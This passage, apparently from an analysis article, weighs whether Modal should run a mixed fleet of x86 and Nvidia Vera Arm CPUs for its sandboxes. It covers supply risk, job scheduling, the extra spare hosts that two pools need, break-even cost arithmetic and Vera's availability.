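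Supply may be another reason to use more than one kind of CPU. In Oracle's customer testimonial *Modal Labs solves AI compute snags for developers with OCI AI Infrastructure*, Bernhardsson says Modal used to struggle to get reliable access to Nvidia GPUs at scale. That experience gives Modal reason to avoid depending on one new CPU. Uber added Arm partly to secure its supply of hardware and lower its costs.

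A mixed fleet also gives Modal more bargaining power, especially with Nvidia, which already supplies its GPUs. Once customers' images work on Arm, Modal could also rent other Arm chips, such as Amazon's Graviton or Google's Axion, so much of the porting work would still be useful if Vera turned out to be too expensive. Google advertises up to 65% better price-performance for Axion than for comparable servers on its cloud.

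OpenAI also has doubts about Vera's maturity. It uses AMD's Turin to host its own AI chip, Jalapeño. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hardware vice-president, Robert Ho, called that choice "pragmatic" and standalone Vera "a little bit behind" in maturity. This is only indirect evidence about Modal's case, because hosting AI chips is different work from running sandboxes, but a new server chip can have faults that appear only after months of use.

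Nvidia, by contrast, recommends a single type of CPU. In its own comparison of 100-megawatt data centres, which Coutand summarises, Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip and runs agents twice as fast as the most efficient x86 chip. Even if those figures are right, they leave out software that cannot move to Arm. A fleet that mixes two x86 chips can run every existing image on either, but a Vera-only fleet would have to turn some customers away.

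### How a scheduler would assign jobs

Modal's scheduler already decides which host runs each Sandbox. With both x86 and Arm servers, it would first check which instruction sets the image supports. An x86-only image can't run on Vera, and a memory snapshot can be restored only on the type of server that created it. Among the remaining hosts, the scheduler could compare spare capacity, price and how well similar jobs have run before.

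Suppose a customer requests 5,000 Sandboxes for a training job, with an image that supports both instruction sets. The scheduler sends the job to Vera hosts because it will keep many cores busy at once, which is when Modal found Vera's largest lead. If the Vera hosts have room for only 4,000 Sandboxes, the scheduler can delay the rest or put them on x86 hosts, as long as it keeps all the attempts at each task together. A single agent that uses an old closed-source compiler goes to an x86 host, even if the Vera hosts are less busy.

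Jamet and Bernabeu found that most applications on Adevinta's platform did not specify a processor type, so the company faced changing the settings of 5,000 applications before it could offer any Arm machines. Modal can avoid this by treating every existing image as x86-only by default until someone builds and tests an Arm version. It could then copy Google's method and move a small share of a customer's jobs first. But Google monitors programs whose normal behaviour it knows, whereas an agent's code may crash because the model made a mistake. Modal would therefore have to compare failure rates across many runs on both kinds of host before attributing failures to Arm.

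### What two pools cost

Any cloud company needs spare hosts for busy periods, and it needs more of them if it splits its fleet. In a hypothetical example, demand averages 1,000 hosts with a standard deviation of 60, and the company keeps two standard deviations in reserve. A single pool then needs 1,120 hosts.

Now suppose 60% of the work can run only in one pool and 40% only in the other. If the two demands vary independently and each has a variance in proportion to its size, their standard deviations are

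60 × √0.6 ≈ 46.5 and 60 × √0.4 ≈ 37.9

The reserve becomes 2 × (46.5 + 37.9) ≈ 169 hosts instead of 120, so the company needs about 4% more hosts in total. Sudden large jobs are a bigger problem. A job that needs 100 extra hosts fits within the single pool's reserve of 120 but exceeds both smaller reserves, 93 and 76.

Images that support both instruction sets remove much of this problem, because their jobs can run in whichever pool has room. x86-only jobs still can't use an idle Vera host. Google ported thousands of smaller applications partly because its Arm machines would otherwise have been underused, but it found that it did not have to port everything to use those machines well.

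Two pools also mean more work for Modal's engineers, who have to build and store two versions of many images, test each host software update on both pools, and investigate faults that appear on only one. Modal already runs some Sandboxes with gVisor and others as full virtual machines, according to its *VM Sandboxes*, so offering both options on Vera would give it four combinations to maintain.

### When the cheaper chip is worth it

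The saving from a mixed fleet depends on how much of the work can move, what a Vera host costs and how much more it does. If an all-x86 fleet costs 1, a newly bought mixed fleet costs

(share that stays on x86) + (share that moves) × (price ratio ÷ throughput ratio)

Suppose 60% of the work can move and a Vera host costs 1.5 times as much as an x86 host. At Modal's maximum of twice the throughput, the cost is

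0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.85

The mixed fleet is 15% cheaper. If Vera has only 1.3 times the throughput, similar to the lead that Prime Intellect measured over an AMD chip, the cost is

0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.09

The mixed fleet is then about 9% more expensive. The table shows the cost for other cases at the same hypothetical price.

| Vera's throughput per host | 30% of work moves | 60% moves | 90% moves |
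|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times x86 | 105% | 109% | 114% |
| 1.5 times x86 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.75 times x86 | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| 2 times x86 | 93% | 85% | 78% |

Vera saves money only if it delivers more throughput per dollar than the Intel and AMD servers. Porting more software to it increases the resulting gain or loss. Modal should therefore measure Vera's throughput on customers' jobs at normal loads before spending much on moving the more difficult ones.

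The calculation leaves out the extra reserve and the engineering work. A 4% larger fleet would raise the 85% figure to about 89%. Engineering costs depend less on the size of the fleet, so they matter more to a small company. A hypothetical porting team costing $5 million a year would use up the entire 15% saving on a $33 million fleet, but only a tenth of the saving on a $330 million one.

### When Vera will be available

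Nvidia said in March that Vera was in full production and that partners would offer it in the second half of 2026. Modal received its first Vera server the week before its 19 October post and does not appear to have said yet when customers will get access.

Renting more servers should be easier now that Oracle offers standalone Vera, as Roach reported on 28 October. The chips are available on Oracle's Superclusters, which are large groups of connected AI servers. Modal already rents bare-metal servers (whole machines without Oracle's virtualisation software) from Oracle, so it may be able to add Vera through an existing supplier. The hourly rate it would pay is not public. Amazon is further behind. NVIDIA (2026) announced in late August that Amazon's cloud division had received its first Vera server and that the two companies were working to bring the chip to Amazon's cloud.
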